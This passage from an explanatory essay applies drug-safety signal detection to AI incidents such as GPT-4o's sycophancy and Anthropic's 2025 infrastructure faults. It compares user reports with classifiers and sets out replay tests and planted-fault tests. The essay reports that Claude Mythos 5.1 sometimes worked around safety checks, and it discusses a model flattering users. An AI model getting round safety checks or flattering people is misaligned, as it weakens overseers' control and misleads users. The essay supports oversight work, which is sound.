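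That would have required someone to create the code in advance and users to complain about being flattered, and neither was likely. After the full release, coded complaints could have saved three days at most, because OpenAI took only about that long to act. The expert testers had given the earliest warning, and when only a handful of people say that something feels wrong, reading their comments is more useful than calculating a ratio. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over such concerns even when the ratings look good.

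The public complaints are also hard to date. Dai and colleagues place the update and the first complaints in the third week of April, slightly before the rollout that OpenAI describes. Some early complaints may therefore have been about a previous version, and only reports that recorded the model version could show whether they were.

### Claude's faults in August and September 2025

The faults in Claude were much harder to see. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that users began to report worse answers in early August, but the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company started to investigate only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It eventually found three separate faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

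One fault sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and a third made the system choose worse words. According to The Decoder, the symptoms varied between platforms and models, which made the causes hard to find. The longest fault affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse from 29 August (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, *9th September 2025*, 2025). Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had identified the root causes, according to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025).

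The early complaints looked like noise because the routing fault at first affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, by Anthropic's count. In the worst hour, it affected 16%. Apart from Anthropic's two percentages, the figures in this table are invented. They assume that one ordinary conversation in 1,000 leads to a complaint and that a faulty one is ten times as likely to do so.

| Per 100,000 conversations | 0.8% affected | 16% affected |
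|---|---|---|
| Complaints without the fault | 100 | 100 |
| Complaints with the fault | 107 | 244 |
| Complaints from the wrong servers | 8, where 0.8 were expected | 160, where 16 were expected |

If 100 complaints a day are normal, the daily total will often vary between 80 and 120 by chance, so nobody would notice 107, though a rise to 244 would be obvious. But the eight complaints from the wrong servers are ten times the expected number, and the lower bound of their IC is about 1.5, which is high enough for an alert on the first day.

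Assuming invented complaint rates, coded reports could therefore have revealed this fault in the first weeks of August, but only if each report had recorded which kind of server produced the answer. A log of just the model version and the product would have missed the fault until it grew. The odd characters would have been easier to catch, because almost nobody normally complains about random foreign letters in an English answer, so a few such reports would far exceed the expected count.

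Anthropic's tests didn't show the decline that users described. The company explains that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy rules limited its engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users could see both the mistake and the conversation, which is a good reason to collect their reports in a form engineers can use.

### A fault that monitoring found in 2026

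Anthropic's internal monitoring found rare cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks. Exits and complaints would probably not have revealed them, though Anthropic hasn't published a comparison. The model was trying to complete the task, so it had no reason to exit or object. The user usually wanted the task done and might never have learned how the model did it. There would probably have been too few reports, if any, to compute a ratio.

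### When complaints exist and nobody acts

An early alert is of little use if its recipient dismisses it. In September 2016, the American bank Wells Fargo was fined because, to meet sales targets, its staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the bank's regulators, admitted in a 2017 review of its own work that its examiners had known in January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the incentive scheme. The regulator found no evidence that the examiners had followed up properly.

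The American car safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, missed a deadlier pattern. Some General Motors cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. In 2007 an official at the agency proposed investigating airbags that hadn't inflated, citing 29 complaints and four fatal crashes. A panel saw no clear trend and declined to investigate. General Motors began to recall the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

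A higher ratio might not have persuaded the panel, because it already had the complaints. Better coding of the complaints might have helped, although this is speculation. Some owners complained that the engine had stalled and others that the airbags had failed, and filing these under separate codes can hide their common cause. As a safeguard, an AI developer can require a written reason and a named person whenever someone closes a serious alert, and reopen the alert automatically if more reports arrive.

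### Reports compared with classifiers

A developer can look for a problem without waiting for volunteered reports, by running a classifier (a model trained or instructed to recognise that problem) over all its traffic or a random sample. Drug regulators have no real equivalent, because they can't watch every patient who takes a medicine.

| | Voluntary reports | Classifiers on traffic |
|---|---|---|
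| Unforeseen problems | Can reveal them if someone notices and complains | Miss them unless the definition happens to fit |
| Harm that the user welcomes | Rarely reported | Can detect it |
| Errors discovered later, outside the conversation | Can reveal them | Usually miss them |
| True frequency | Unknown | Can be estimated from a sample |
| Main source of error | Who chooses to report | How the developer defines the problem |

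Classifiers can also find much that an exit log misses. Only about 6% of the conversations in which Anthropic's graders detected frustration or distress in Claude Opus 5 were the kinds that the company mainly designed its exit tool for.

However, classifiers need a definition of the problem they detect, and OpenAI had no definition of sycophancy in its release tests. Clio doesn't need one because it groups all conversations by topic, but a conversation that contains an invented court case looks like any other conversation about law until someone checks whether the case exists.

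Rare problems are difficult for classifiers too. If a fault occurs in 0.01% of outputs, the upper limit of Anthropic's figure for the workarounds by Mythos 5.1, ten million outputs would include about 1,000 faulty ones. A hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal ones would find about 900 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of its flags would be right. A random sample would need about 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of including even one faulty output.

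Reports and classifiers can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. When reviewers confirm a new kind of problem from reports, the developer can write a classifier for it and run it over stored conversations to measure how common the problem is. OpenAI did something similar when it added sycophancy tests after the complaints. A classifier can also show which problems users rarely report. For known, severe dangers, continuous classifiers should come first, because waiting for a volunteered report would be irresponsible.

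### Testing a system on past incidents

A developer can test its own alert system on past incidents. For each one, it restores the log as it stood on successive days and records when the first alert would have appeared. It then compares that date with the day someone first suspected the problem, which may be much earlier than the public announcement. Internal messages and support tickets can help establish when that suspicion arose.

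The test must use only information that was available at the time. If the developer created a code for flattery in May 2025, a replay of April can't use that code unless the system would have proposed it by itself in April. The VAERS myocarditis replay didn't meet this condition, because the researchers already knew which side effect to test.

The developer also needs cases where nothing was wrong. It can copy Harpaz and colleagues by pairing tasks from real incidents with reasons from other incidents and checking that no evidence connects them. It can also shuffle the reasons among the reports, a check based on Candore and colleagues' experiment with random pairs. If the system still raises nearly as many alerts, most of the real alerts are probably noise.

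Few developers will have enough incidents to estimate a system's sensitivity precisely. If a system catches seven out of ten, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. The incidents are also an unrepresentative sample, because they include only problems that somebody eventually found.

### Planting faults and tracking alerts

Planted faults help with both difficulties. A developer could introduce a harmless, reversible fault, such as wrong units in recipes or broken formatting in code, into a small release for users who have agreed to such tests. The people who review alerts shouldn't know about the fault. The developer then measures each step separately, as in this invented example.

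| Step | Conversations or reports remaining |
|---|---|
| Conversations with the fault | 10,000 |
| Users who complain | 50 |
| Complaints with the correct task and reason | 35 |
| Reports left after removal of duplicates | 30 |
| Reports received before the first alert | 12 |

Here the system misses 99.5% of the faulty conversations but detects the fault. The largest loss occurs before reports reach the log, so a clearer feedback button might help more than a better formula. Adding fake reports directly to the log would be easier, but it would test only the statistics and the reviewers. Volunteers who expect faults may complain more than ordinary users, which would make the system look more sensitive than it is.

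A planted fault should never involve dangerous advice or deception, so this method can't show how readily people report the most serious problems. The developer should also remove reports of planted faults afterwards, or they will raise the expected counts for real faults.

Once the system is running, the developer should record every alert's date, outcome and resulting action, much as EMA does. The developer should also list every problem it learned of in another way, through the press, a classifier or an employee, and check whether the system had raised an alert. Without that list, the developer can calculate how many alerts were right but not how many problems the system missed.

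*vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a live test of a new ranking method at the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring centre. The centre scored drug-reaction pairs with at most 30 reports, where the drug was new and the reaction serious. The score combined disproportionality (how much more often a pair was reported than expected) with how complete, recent and geographically widespread the reports were. Experts then assessed the pairs from the highest score down. A developer could rank complaints about its models the same way, but should also review some low-scoring ones to see what the ranking misses.

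### How many alerts would be right

These tests provide the detection rate and the false alarm rate, which determine a reviewer's workload. Suppose a system checks 10,000 pairs of task and reason, of which 20 involve real problems. If it detects 70% of the real problems and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other pairs, it would raise 14 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so about 22% of its alerts would be right.

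The false alerts outnumber the true ones because harmless pairs are much more common, so the result depends heavily on how many pairs the developer checks and how many of them involve real problems.

| Invented system | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 pairs, 20 real problems | 14 | 50 | 22% |
| The same pairs, but only 5 real problems | 3.5 | 50 | 7% |
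| 200,000 pairs, 20 real problems | 14 | 1,000 | 1.4% |
| 10,000 pairs and 20 real problems, with a stricter threshold that detects 50% and wrongly flags 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

By the standards of drug safety, 22% would be a good result. EMA's early study required 7.2 evaluations for each side effect caught early, or 14%, and Candore and colleagues found that 4–14% of alerts were right when an alert required at least five reports. A developer can also check an alert more easily than a regulator, because it can replay the conversations.

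The stricter threshold cuts the number of alerts from 64 to 20 but misses four more real problems. If each review takes half a day, the extra 44 alerts take 22 working days to review, or about five and a half days for each additional problem found. That time is worth spending to find a problem such as dangerous medical advice but not to find broken formatting, so the developer should set a lower threshold for the more serious reasons.
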